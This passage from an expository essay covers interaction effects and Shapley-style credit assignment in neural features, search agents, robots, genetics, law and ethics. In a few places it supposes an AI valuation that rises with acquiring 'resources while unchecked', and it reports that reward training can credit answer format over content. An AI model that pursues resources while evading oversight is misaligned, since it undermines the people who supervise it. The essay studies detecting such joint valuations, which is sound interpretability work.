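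This is some of the best evidence that "roughly linear in its concepts" can be a substantive claim about a network. The autoencoder found its features without any information about the model's output on these tasks, and the output was more nearly additive in them than in the alternatives. But a random mixture is a weak comparison, because each new feature contains a bit of every old one. The result doesn't show that these features are the most additive set available, or that they match the model's own concepts.

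### What pairs add

Adding a weight for each of the 120 pairs improved the model's predictions in all 18 combinations. Average rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on the 128 unseen subsets, rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959. A model can fit better simply because it has more weights, so Ma and colleagues also replaced the pairs with 120 randomly chosen trios. The pairs predicted better in every combination.

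Adding pairwise terms doesn't always reduce the residual. In the parliament, the residual of 1/4 comes entirely from the three-way interaction, because the interaction between any two parties averages to zero over the two backgrounds, with the third party present or absent.

Ma and colleagues found much larger interactions in a steering experiment, where they added feature directions to the model's activations to change its behaviour instead of removing features already there. They used 16 directions that other researchers had published as ways to raise Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of hard multiple-choice questions. They tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions, then fitted their models on half of the combinations and tested them on the rest.

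| | Residual | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| With pairs | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

The separate effects of these directions predicted their joint effect poorly, and including pairs still left almost 40% of the variation unexplained. This may be partly because each answer counts only as right or wrong, so a direction that raises the score of the correct option has no measured effect until that option overtakes the others. Including pairs raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 on chemistry questions but lowered it in four of the 14 subjects, most of all in law, from 0.51 to 0.42.

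### A strong joint effect behind a small residual

A small residual limits how much interactions matter on average over random subsets, but it constrains any one interaction much less. Suppose R and E are two of the 16 features and together add 10 only when both are present, while each of the other 14 features adds 10 regardless of what else is present. The 14 separate effects contribute 350 to the variance, and R and E contribute 18.75. The residual is 6.25/368.75, or 0.017, which is near the bottom of the range in the 18 later-layer tests. Yet R and E together add as much as each of the other features does. If they added 25 instead, the residual would be 0.084, about the same as the highest median.

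Valuations that require many features are harder still to detect. If eight features together added 10 only when all eight were present, and the other eight added 10 each, the residual would be about 0.002. A random subset contains all eight once in 256 times, so a sample of 384 subsets would include them all only once or twice. Neither the additive nor the pairwise model would reveal the interaction.

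The reported residuals are medians, so half of the prompts have larger ones. In Llama, the median for choosing "he" or "she" was 0.082, but one prompt that Ma and colleagues show had a residual of 0.168. The main tests also didn't include any judgements of how good something is. The results make it plausible that much of a network's valuation is additive in features like these, but they don't rule out a plan that becomes attractive only when two or three particular features occur together.

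The residual can also be low when an agent's want depends strongly on a combination of concepts, if the autoencoder has a separate feature for that combination, such as "resources while unchecked".

### Products of features

In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) treat such combined features as a defect. In their example, an ordinary autoencoder can represent the word "Starbucks" as a "star" feature plus a "coffee" feature, which doesn't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both. Alternatively, it can use a separate feature for the company, which hides the connection to the parts. Psychologists faced a similar choice when they assigned a unique cue to a light and a tone presented together.

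PolySAE finds features in the usual way but adds products to the reconstruction:

activation ≈ constant + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₖdᵢⱼₖ.

When "star" and "coffee" are both active, the activation moves in an extra direction that neither feature has alone. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own direction. PolySAE therefore computes a small number of weighted sums of the feature strengths, typically 64, and squares and cubes those. Squaring a weighted sum produces a product for every pair of features in it. For GPT-2 Small, this adds only about 3% to the number of parameters.

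Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary autoencoders in 12 settings, covering four language models and three training methods. They tested how well a single feature could sort texts by properties such as topic, sentiment and language. On a standard accuracy measure, PolySAE scored about 8 points higher on average. The gain was over 10 points for GPT-2 Small but between 0.7 and 4.7 points for Gemma 2 2B, the largest model.

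The products hardly improved the reconstruction, although they make the decoder strictly more flexible. The error was lower than the ordinary autoencoder's in only three of the 12 settings. Ordinary features were already reproducing most of what the products capture, perhaps by using separate features for combinations.

The strength of a pair's product term was almost unrelated to how often its two features occurred together (r = 0.06), whereas the covariance between features in the ordinary autoencoder followed co-occurrence closely (r = 0.82). Many of the products lack an obvious meaning. Koromilas and colleagues had a language model rate how well each of 70,000 pairs with non-negligible products matched the idea its two features suggest, and about 12% scored above 0.9.

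The PolySAE paper also used pairs of features to steer GPT-2. Adding PolySAE's "Canada" and "oil" directions made the model complete a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", whereas the ordinary autoencoder's directions led to "Trans Mountain". For 21 of 27 such concepts, PolySAE's directions raised the target word's rank more than the ordinary ones did. But the steering vector was the sum of the two features' own directions, without the product term. The experiment therefore shows that training with products gave better single features, but it doesn't test whether the products themselves affect the output.

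PolySAE's product terms describe how features combine to form an activation, while the additivity residual measures how the later layers respond to that activation.

### Too many subsets to score

Sixteen features are few enough to study in detail, but a page of text has hundreds of words, and a language model has over a thousand attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Even an index limited to small sets becomes unmanageable at that size, because 100 words form about 75 million sets of five.

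An earlier remedy, *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023), used sampling. It expresses any interaction measure that satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms as a weighted sum of v(T) over all subsets T. The weight depends only on the size of T and its overlap with the set being measured, so each run of the model improves the estimate for every set, whereas older methods needed separate runs for different sets. But the tests on real models used only 14 ingredients, either words or regions of an image, and the largest budget was 16,384 runs, enough to run every subset of 14 ingredients. A synthetic test used up to 30 ingredients.

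### Searching for a few strong interactions

To go further, a method has to make assumptions about the interactions, and in *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) assume that only a few are large and that those involve few words. They run the model with some words masked and describe the scores with Fourier coefficients instead of joint terms. The coefficient of a set is the average of v over all subsets of the words, with the sign reversed for subsets that contain an odd number of the set's members. For a pair, it is a quarter of the Banzhaf interaction. Averaging keeps random errors small, whereas a joint term for five words adds and subtracts 32 scores, so their errors accumulate.

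SPEX chooses its masks so that each measurement yields the sum of many coefficients. Few coefficients are large, so most sums include at most one of them. SPEX then repeats the measurements with certain words switched between masked and unmasked, which reverses a coefficient's sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words. A decoding procedure from telecommunications uses the pattern of reversals to identify the words in the set. SPEX subtracts the coefficients it has found from the sums and searches again. For 100 words and sets of up to five, this takes about 20,000 runs, and the method has handled inputs of about 1,000 words.

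In one test of SPEX, a language model received 128 sentences and a question whose answer depended on three of them. The strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the same three sentences that human annotators had marked.

Another test shows how credits for single words can mislead. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words, those two plus "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms cut the failure rate to nearly zero. This resembles the either-suffices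 game, in which removing one ingredient leaves the effect in place. Finding out whether all four words were necessary would require replacing other subsets of them too.

### Letting trees find the interactions

Running a large model twenty thousand times takes a lot of computation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold by also using the fact that when a large set has a large coefficient, the sets made by dropping one member usually do too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, this held for more than 80% of such subsets. ProxySPEX fits decision trees, which predict a score through a series of yes-or-no questions about which words are present, and extracts the interactions from the trees. On reviews and passages of 256 to 512 words, it predicted the model's output better than additive methods did.

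This regularity can hold even when words have a strong effect together and none alone. In the both-needed game, R and E each do nothing alone, yet the four Fourier coefficients are 2.5, −2.5, −2.5 and 2.5. A pure joint term always has nonzero coefficients on every subset of its members, so it satisfies the regularity. The enemy's defeat doesn't, because only the pair has a nonzero coefficient apart from the constant. A tree splits on one ingredient at a time, and neither "is it the enemy?" nor "do they lose?" improves the prediction by itself. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their method does worse on functions like this.

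Experiments have to establish whether only a few interactions are strong. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that in the language models it examined, only a small fraction of interactions were relatively large and most were close to zero. Researchers can ignore interactions for some purposes, such as finding the important parts of a model, which is easier than predicting the effect of removing several of them together. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used an additive method to search for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B relies on for arithmetic problems. With 300 runs, it covered all 1,024 heads and did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 runs on 96 heads, although ProxySPEX's own experiments had used 5,000 runs.

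Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees but combines them with sampling. It can use the same runs to estimate what the trees missed and add a correction. Across 54 data sets it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an older regression method, and it worked with more than 1,000 ingredients. Without the correction, the result describes the trees rather than the model. But the correction is noisy. For sets of k ingredients out of n, the noise stays small only if the number of runs is far above n^(k−1), which for trios among 100 words means far more than 10,000 runs. They therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 ingredients. For larger problems, it often made the estimates worse.

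In their usual form, these methods explain a model's response to one input, so they find interactions only among ingredients in that input. They could detect the joint value of R and E only if someone wrote a prompt that included both the resources and the lack of checking.

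## Search agents whose trained skills pay only together

A system's ingredients can also be skills it learned in training. If there are only a few, researchers can score every combination instead of guessing which interactions are strong. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) did this in *CO-GRAFT* for search agents, which are language models that write search queries and read the returned passages before answering a question. Most of the agents come from the *Search-R1* project (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which uses reinforcement learning to reward an agent when its final answer exactly matches the reference answer.

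Chandradevan and colleagues divide a gain in accuracy, not a learned value estimate. An accuracy of 44.2% is the share of questions answered correctly, and the agent doesn't have to represent it internally. In Beechey and colleagues' terms, it is an outcome, not a prediction. Search-R1 agents can be trained with PPO or GRPO. PPO trains a value function to predict the reward, which is a learned value estimate, while GRPO uses the average reward of several answers to the same question instead. Most of the results below are for GRPO agents, whose training involved no learned value estimate. The arithmetic of joint terms and Shapley values is the same for accuracy as for value estimates, but an interaction between skills in the accuracy doesn't show that any value estimate contains one.

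### Two models writing one transcript

Chandradevan and colleagues split everything an agent writes into four roles. Reasoning is the thinking text before each action, decision is the choice between searching and answering, query is the text of a search, and answer is the final answer. In each run, they assign each role to either the trained model or the same model before reinforcement learning. The two models take turns writing one transcript, each continuing from all the text so far, and the search engine responds live. A model normally writes its reasoning and the marker for its next action together, so the program discards that marker and has the model with the decision role write a new one.

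Either the trained model or the original can fill each of the four roles, which gives 16 combinations. Chandradevan and colleagues scored each combination on the same 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, and on 1,000 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. The subset value v(S) is the accuracy when the trained model fills the roles in S and the original fills the rest.

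The baseline for a skill is therefore the original model's version of it, which is a more natural stand-in than a blank. But a mixed transcript can be unlike anything either model would write alone, so a joint term may partly reflect how poorly the two models continue each other's text. The switching program itself seems sound, because when one model held all four roles, the program's accuracy was within about a point of the standard Search-R1 program's in 28 of 32 comparisons and within 2.3 points in the rest.

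### Reasoning that pays alone and reasoning that doesn't

Qwen2.5-3B base and Llama-3.2-3B base are language models with about three billion parameters that have not been trained to follow instructions. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 15.8% to 45.2% and the Llama model's from 12.6% to 44.2%. Judged by accuracy alone, the two models look almost the same. The table compares them with Qwen2.5-3B instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, whose accuracy rose from 21.8% to 41.3%. The table's figures are in percentage points of accuracy, and its last column is calculated from the published joint terms.

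| Agent | Gain from trained reasoning alone | Shapley value of reasoning | Loss if the original model does the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 18.8 | 20.6 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 0.1 | 10.3 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 11.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

For the Llama agent, the Shapley value of reasoning is

0.1 + (8.8 + 0.4 + 2.1)/2 + (7.0 + 4.0 + 0.5)/3 + 2.8/4 = 10.3.

Pairs of skills contribute 5.7 points of this, and larger groups contribute 4.5. The joint term for reasoning and decision is 8.8, the largest of any pair. Adding the joint terms to the starting score of 12.6% gives the accuracy of all 16 combinations to within a few tenths of a point.

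| Trained roles | Neither decision nor query | Decision | Query | Decision and query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reasoning nor answer | 12.6 | 10.1 | 15.0 | 10.1 |
| Reasoning | 12.7 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 26.4 |
| Answer | 19.6 | 17.8 | 21.7 | 18.5 |
| Reasoning and answer | 21.8 | 32.8 | 24.8 | 44.2 |

The trained decision lowers accuracy in all four comparisons without trained reasoning and raises it in all four with trained reasoning, by 6.3 to 19.4 points. Because the effect changes direction, no order-preserving rescaling of accuracy can remove the interaction. The interaction between reasoning and decision also grows when the other roles are trained, from 8.8 when the original model writes the queries and answers to 22.6 when the trained model does.

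Chandradevan and colleagues report that accuracy varies by about one point between identical runs. If these errors are independent, a pair's joint term is uncertain by about two points and the four-way term by about four. The 8.8 is therefore well above the noise, but the four-way term of 2.8 could be noise.

For a developer who can transfer only one skill, the first column of the first table is the relevant one. Trained reasoning alone gives the Qwen base model almost two-thirds of its total gain, but it gives the Llama model nothing. The last column is relevant to deciding whether a skill can safely be lost, and the two base models are almost equal there. For the Llama agent, the Shapley value of 10.3 is a poor guide to either decision.

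In the instruct model, the skills overlap. The four separate gains add up to 34.6 points, but the full gain is only 19.5, and all six pair terms are negative. Removing the trained version of any one role reduces the gain by at most 5.8 points, but because the skills overlap, these small losses don't mean that training achieved little.

### A negative share for reasoning

Chandradevan and colleagues also report each Shapley value as a percentage of the gain when the gain is at least four points. For Llama-3.2-1B instruct on Natural Questions, the shares are −23% for reasoning, 41% for decision, 16% for query and 66% for answer. The gain is 16.1 points, so trained reasoning lowers accuracy by about 3.7 points, averaged over all orders in which the four roles can be introduced.

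Trained reasoning can have a negative Shapley value and still improve the finished agent, so the −23% share does not show that training damaged the model's reasoning or that restoring the original reasoning would help. Suppose trained reasoning lowers the score by 10 points when at most one other role is trained, lowers it by 5 when two are, and raises it by 10 when all three are. Its Shapley value would be −3.75, but switching back to the original model's reasoning would make the finished agent 10 points worse. Chandradevan and colleagues publish joint terms for only four agents, and this is not one of them, so the pattern behind the −23% is unknown. On HotpotQA, the same agent's reasoning share was 1%.

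Reasoning's share can also depend on the training algorithm. Qwen2.5-7B base gained 22.7 points on Natural Questions under GRPO and 20.8 under PPO, but reasoning's share was 40% under GRPO and −27% under PPO. The PPO agent searched four times per question, the maximum allowed, and the decision role received 77% of its credit.

A component with negative credit is sometimes worth removing. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) scored all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to language-model agents, such as tools, memory and planning instructions. On school maths problems, planning had a Shapley value of −0.057, and removing it from the full agent raised accuracy from 24% to 42%. That comparison used only 100 questions, but it is the right kind of test. For the Llama agent, the same test would compare the fully trained agent with one whose reasoning comes from the original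 model. Chandradevan and colleagues already ran both as part of their 16 combinations.

### Credit for writing the answer in the right form

In an example from *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the reference answer is "Barack Obama", and exact matching gives a score of 0 to a model that replies with a full sentence naming him as the 44th president. An agent can therefore gain accuracy by learning to write short answers, without knowing anything more.

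Chandradevan and colleagues recomputed the credits with more lenient scoring, such as accepting any answer that contains the reference answer. For Qwen2.5-7B base on Natural Questions, the answer role's share of the gain fell from 38% under exact matching (8.6 of 22.7 points) to −5% under lenient scoring. Most of the role's original credit was evidently for the form of the answer, not its content. The 43-point difference between the two shares isn't meaningful by itself, because lenient scoring also changes the total gain.

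The 38% indicates that trained answer-writing helps under this scorer, but the −5% indicates that it doesn't produce more correct answers. If another program has to read the answers, their form matters, but there may be ways to get it that take less compute than reinforcement learning. The result doesn't hold for every model. For Llama-3.2-1B instruct, the answer role kept substantial credit under lenient scoring, so its answers had improved in content too.

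Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, found a similar effect in models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Under the standard scoring programs, four such models gained an average of 22.5 points on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. When Lyu scored the same outputs with a program that recognised an answer wherever the model stated it, the average gain was 4.0 points. Before this training, the models had often given the right letter in a sentence, where the standard programs didn't look for it. In a larger model trained by a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from answer format.

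### What the names of the roles cover

Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that better queries are not the main source of the gains, and put the query share at no more than 15%, although a few shares in their results are 16%. Queries can still have a large effect when their share is this small. For the Llama-3.2-3B base agent, the query share on Natural Questions is 15%, or 4.8 points, but the finished agent's score falls by 11.4 points (from 44.2% to 32.8%) when the original model writes the queries instead. Better queries help this agent mainly when the trained model also reasons and decides.

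The query share also describes only what this training changed. Jiang and colleagues trained a searcher, which writes queries, selects passages and decides when to stop, and left the model that writes the answer unchanged. With a Qwen2.5-7B model writing the answers, average accuracy on six sets of questions was 56.1%, compared with 48.5% with a single ordinary search. A low query share is therefore not evidence that improving search further would help little.

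The decision role may also lack the skill its name suggests. Chandradevan and colleagues replaced the trained decision with a fixed number of searches for every question, and the best fixed number scored within a point of the trained agent. The agent had apparently learned how often to search on a given kind of task, not how to judge whether it had enough evidence. They tested only two agents and chose the best number on the same questions they used for scoring, which favours the fixed rule.

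Reasoning is the broadest role, since it includes planning, reading the passages and possibly stating the answer. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) show that a model can do work outside its named role. They trained a system in which one model breaks a question into smaller ones and a weaker model answers them. During training, the share of smaller questions containing the correct answer rose from 14% to 60%. When they penalised the first model for departing from its role, 86% of the system's gain disappeared. Similarly, a trained model could write the answer into its reasoning for the original model to copy, and the credit would go to reasoning.

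### A pair effect averaged over contexts

The same problem arises in robots, with many more ingredients. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm using four inputs: a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the robot's own position and a written instruction. They divided each of 30 tasks into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as a separate ingredient, giving 12 to 24 per task. To remove an ingredient, they replaced it with an average image, an average position or an empty instruction, and let the robot continue from the resulting state. A subset's value is the robot's chance of completing the task, which is again an outcome, not an estimate.

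For a pair of inputs from different phases, Kim and Park sampled 32 sets of other inputs, computed the four-term interaction on each and averaged the results. They write that this average is "not an approximation of the Shapley interaction index", a sensible caution given how widely indices can disagree. But the two may be closer than that suggests, because Kim and Park chose the sets so that all sizes were evenly represented, as they are in the Shapley interaction index. If all sets of a given size were also equally likely, the expected average would equal the index.

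An average of this kind can differ a lot from the interaction on any one background. For the Llama search agent, the interaction between reasoning and decision is 8.8, 12.8, 15.8 or 22.6, depending on which other roles are trained. Weighting each background size equally gives an average of 15.2, which isn't the interaction on any of the four backgrounds.

Kim and Park picked the strongest pairs in each task and measured them again on 32 new sets, to guard against pairs that had looked strong by chance. The 52 positive pairs had an average effect of +0.182, or 18 percentage points in the chance of success. The 38 negative pairs averaged −0.066, with less agreement from pair to pair, and 60 pairs chosen for having almost no effect averaged +0.006.

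They also report that in negatively interacting pairs, the later input added 3.3 times as much when the earlier one was missing (0.082 versus 0.025). This follows almost directly from how they chose the pairs, because a negative interaction means the later input adds more without the earlier one. The repeated measurements are better evidence that some inputs can partly replace others.

A developer can use the +0.182 interaction to find inputs that the robot needs together, such as the wrist camera early in a task and the robot's own position later. To predict what happens when one sensor fails while the others work, the developer needs the interaction with all the other inputs present, which Kim and Park calculate separately. Under those conditions, they looked at pairs where losing the earlier input had pushed the arm off its usual path. The later input made up for the loss in 81% of the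 negative pairs and 6% of the positive ones.

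## Older disputes over dividing credit: genes and environment, parts and wholes

Geneticists argued about averages over contexts decades before anyone computed them for robots. They asked how much of a trait, such as height, comes from genes and how much from environment. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of his 1974 paper, argued that this question has no answer for an individual. One of his targets was the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had argued in 1969 that IQ was so heritable that environment could not explain the gap in average scores between black and white Americans.

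### Bricks, mortar and the height of a plant

If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin says, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. He thinks it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

Suppose a grower tests two strains of a plant in two soils and records these average heights in centimetres.

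| | Poor soil | Rich soil |
|---|---|---|
| Strain A | 80 | 100 |
| Strain B | 40 | 140 |

A plant of strain B in rich soil is 60 cm taller than a plant of strain A in poor soil. If we start with strain A in poor soil and change the strain first, we lose 40 cm, and the better soil then adds 100 cm. If we change the soil first, we gain 20 cm, and the new strain then adds 40 cm. The strain therefore accounts for either −40 or +40 of the extra 60 cm, depending on the order. Examining the plant won't show which figure is right, because its genes and soil acted together throughout its growth.

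Lewontin distinguishes this from asking whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from many ordinary genes interacting with the environment, a question research can sometimes answer. Those are alternative explanations, and a patient may fit one and not the other. He thinks the old quarrel over nature and nurture arose because people treated genes and environment as alternatives of this kind.

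### What the analysis of variance measures

Biologists usually ask instead how much of the variation in a population goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. The standard method, the analysis of variance, splits each plant's departure from the overall average into parts:

height − overall average = (strain average − overall average) + (soil average − overall average) + interaction + random error.

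It then compares the size of these parts across the population. In a field where all four combinations are equally common, and ignoring random error, both strains average 90 cm, so strain accounts for none of the variation. The soils average 60 and 120 cm. Soil accounts for 69% of the variation, and interaction for the other 31%. In a second field, where 95% of the plants of each strain are in rich soil, strain accounts for 57% of the variation, soil for 30% and interaction for 13%. The percentages differ only because more of the plants are in rich soil. Each strain responds to soil as it did in the first field.

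Jensen had described the environmental part as the variation that would remain if all genetic differences disappeared. Lewontin points out that this is wrong, as the table shows. The variance in the first field is 1,300. Planting only strain B there would remove all genetic differences but raise the variance to 2,500, because strain B is more sensitive to soil. Planting only strain A would lower it to 100.

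Lewontin therefore wanted geneticists to study the table itself, which they call the norm of reaction. This is seldom possible for people, since nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. But he plotted data on how well fruit fly larvae of different genotypes survived at three temperatures. Many of the lines crossed, so the best genotype at one temperature was often not the best at another.

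He allowed one exception. If strain B were 20 cm taller than strain A in both soils, the difference would be the same in every field, and the analysis of variance would describe the causes correctly. But a small measured interaction is weak evidence for such additivity, because a population seldom covers the whole range of environments. In the example, the interaction's share of the variance fell from 31% to 13% when most of the plants were in one soil. The additivity residual that Ma and colleagues measured for language-model features is also a share of variance, so it depends on how often the experimenter keeps each feature.

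### Contributing and making a difference

Lewontin's conclusion doesn't apply to every case of joint causes. *Apportioning causal responsibility*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010, first published in 1988), begins by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can answer this because Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses and distances, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges and distances, and the two forces add. If gravity pulls the particle with a force of 3 and electricity pulls it the same way with a force of 2, gravity contributes 3 of the total of 5. This answer requires information only about the particle and its surroundings.

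No comparable law gives the height a plant gets from its genes alone. Genes and environment also have no common unit, so we can't say whether a change of strain is bigger than a change of fertiliser. Sober therefore separates the question of how much each cause contributed from the question of how much difference it made. For the particle, both questions have the same answer, because gravity contributes 3 to the force and removing it would reduce the force by 3. For the plant, we can answer only the second question, and we have to compare the plant with other plants to do so.

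The answers can also differ when it is obvious who did what. In Sober's example, Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have shot him if Holmes had not. Holmes alone killed Moriarty, but his shot made no difference to whether Moriarty died.

### Stating the contrast

Sober concluded from cases like these that different sciences understand the problem differently. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, replies that one definition covers them all. Under this definition, a cause's strength is the size of the effect when the cause is present minus the size of the effect when a stated alternative replaces it, with everything else relevant unchanged. Holmes's shot has a strength of 1 compared with nobody firing, and 0 compared with Watson firing.

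Northcott applies this to an invented corn plant that is 145 cm tall, grown from the most expensive of three strains with the best of three fertilisers. Compared with an environment where nothing grows, such as interstellar space, the plant's environment adds 145 cm. Compared with having no working genes, its genes also add 145 cm. But the fertiliser adds only 45 cm compared with the average of the other two, and the strain adds only 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other two. Biologists can say both that genes and environment are inseparable and that environment matters more, because the two statements use different alternatives for comparison.

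This gives a definite number for a single plant, which Lewontin thought impossible. It requires someone to state the alternative and a system that keeps working in the same way when one input changes. The number isn't a share, though, because two causes worth 145 cm each would add up to twice the plant's height. Northcott sees no paradox, since the two causes together are also worth 145 cm compared with having neither. He is right, but the definition then measures only the difference a cause makes. This is the same test as removing R or E from the full plan, where each was worth all 10.

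Northcott also argues that the analysis of variance leads to bad decisions. A farmer gets a yield of 4 from an old greenhouse and an old strain. Replacing only the greenhouse would raise the yield to 6, replacing only the strain would raise it to 8, and replacing both would lower it to 2. She can afford one replacement, so she should buy the strain. But the old and new strains both average 5 across the two greenhouses, so the analysis attributes none of the variation to the strain. Northcott concludes that a farmer relying on it would buy the greenhouse.

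That conclusion doesn't follow from his numbers. The new greenhouse has a lower average yield than the old one, 4 against 6, so a farmer who relied on averages would buy nothing. She would also see that interaction accounts for 80% of the variation, which is a reason not to rely on averages at all. Northcott's main point still holds, because the averages include the yield with both replacements, which is irrelevant to someone who can afford only one.

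### Averaging over what might have happened

Courts sometimes need to divide responsibility for one person's illness among its causes. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, consider a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In a Norwegian study, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both.

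Nobody can know what would have happened to this worker under the other exposures. Luo and colleagues therefore list the possibilities, which they call causal types, and assign responsibility within each one. They assume that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, which leaves five types. The last column shows how common each type could be among workers like this one, given the four risks.

| The worker would get cancer | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share | Proportion of cases |
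|---|---|---|---|
| only with both exposures | 50% | 50% | 67–79% |
| with either exposure | 50% | 50% | 0–12% |
| whenever he smoked | 100% | 0% | 6–18% |
| whenever he was exposed to asbestos | 0% | 100% | 0–12% |
| with or without the exposures | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |

Averaged over the types, smoking gets 51.8% of the responsibility, asbestos gets 45.6%, and background causes get the remaining 2.7%. These figures are exact even though the proportions of the types aren't. To keep the four risks the same, each extra worker who would get cancer with either exposure must come with one more who needs both, one fewer in the smoking row and one fewer in the asbestos row. Smoking gains half the responsibility for each of the two added workers and loses all of it for the one removed from its row, so its total stays the same.

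The first two rows are the both-needed and either-suffices games, and the averages are Shapley values. Smoking adds 0.83 points of risk to a worker without asbestos exposure and 3.84 points to a worker with it. Their mean, 2.335 points, is 51.8% of 4.51.

So Luo and colleagues recover shares of a single case that add up to 100%. They assume that the four risks reflect the effects of the exposures and not other differences between the workers, and that the exposures never protect anyone. They regard the second assumption as supported by the data because the risks rise with each exposure, but average risks could rise even if smoking or asbestos protected a few people.

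The equal split matters most because both exposures were necessary in at least two-thirds of the cases. Under a rule that treats negligent asbestos exposure as more blameworthy, asbestos gets 56–57% and smoking 40–41%. Under a rule that gives smoking more weight, smoking gets 61–62%. A third rule gives 37% to background causes, 33% to smoking and 30% to asbestos. Luo and colleagues say that choosing a rule requires expert knowledge of the field, such as law or epidemiology, and they defend the equal split as symmetric and fair.

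Courts do not always use shares like these. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court considered a case of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, in which exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18%. The court still assigned full responsibility to the workplace exposure because it had materially increased the risk.

### Wholes, parts and the additive fallacy

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about value. In 1903 G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and he called the exceptions organic unities. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives everyday examples, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish, or mediocre footballers who play well together and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

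Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, used this warning to criticize a common method of argument in ethics, comparing two cases that differ in only one factor. The best-known example comes from James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin. Another sets out to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels judged the two men equally bad and inferred that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in euthanasia either.

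Kagan objects that the inference assumes a factor makes the same difference in every setting. A grower who compared the strains only in rich soil would find strain B 40 cm taller, and would be wrong to expect the same in poor soil. The drowning cases can still refute the claim that killing is always worse than letting die, since one exception is enough, but they can't show that killing is never worse.

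According to Kagan, the simple picture of moral factors as weights on a scale makes two assumptions, and a philosopher could give up either one. Additivity holds that the factors' contributions sum to the total. Atomism holds that no factor changes the weight or direction of another's contribution. So it may be possible to keep atomism and drop additivity. Suppose an act's wrongness equals the harm multiplied by 2 if the agent causes it and by 1 if he only allows it. The multipliers never change, but causing the harm rather than allowing it adds 1 to the wrongness when the harm is 1, and 10 when the harm is 10.

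Anyone who takes this option has to explain what a factor contributes, if not the difference it makes. They could draw on the ethics of W. D. Ross, in which features such as keeping a promise each count towards an act's being right. The multiplication example is easier to explain, because the contributions are additive on a logarithmic scale. That explanation doesn't work for a view that philosophers often attribute to Kant, on which happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Because the effect of happiness changes direction, the interaction remains on every scale.

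### When additivity rules nothing out

Brown argues that even Kant's view is compatible with additivity, once additivity is properly defined. Suppose the four possible situations have these values: virtuous and happy 6, virtuous and unhappy 4, vicious and unhappy 2, vicious and happy 0. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" can't be assigned values that simply add up, because happiness adds 2 if she is virtuous and subtracts 2 if she is vicious.

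Brown's answer is that these two claims overlap. He treats any less specific claim that follows from a proposition as part of it. "She is virtuous or happy" follows from both claims, so adding their values counts it twice. The smallest parts that don't overlap are claims that each exclude just one of the four situations. Suppose they have these values:

- "she is not both virtuous and happy": −2
- "she is not both virtuous and unhappy": 0
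- "she is not both vicious and unhappy": 2
- "she is not both vicious and happy": 4

The last three are true of a virtuous, happy person, and their values add up to 6. The sums are also correct for the other three situations. Brown proves that such values exist whatever the values of the complete situations, so additivity in this sense is compatible with every view about them. This resembles the earlier result that any value estimate is linear in some vocabulary.

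One might call this cheating, because Brown works out the values of the parts from the values of the wholes. He agrees that such vague claims are an implausible source of value, but says he is discussing only whether the values of the parts sum to the value of the whole.

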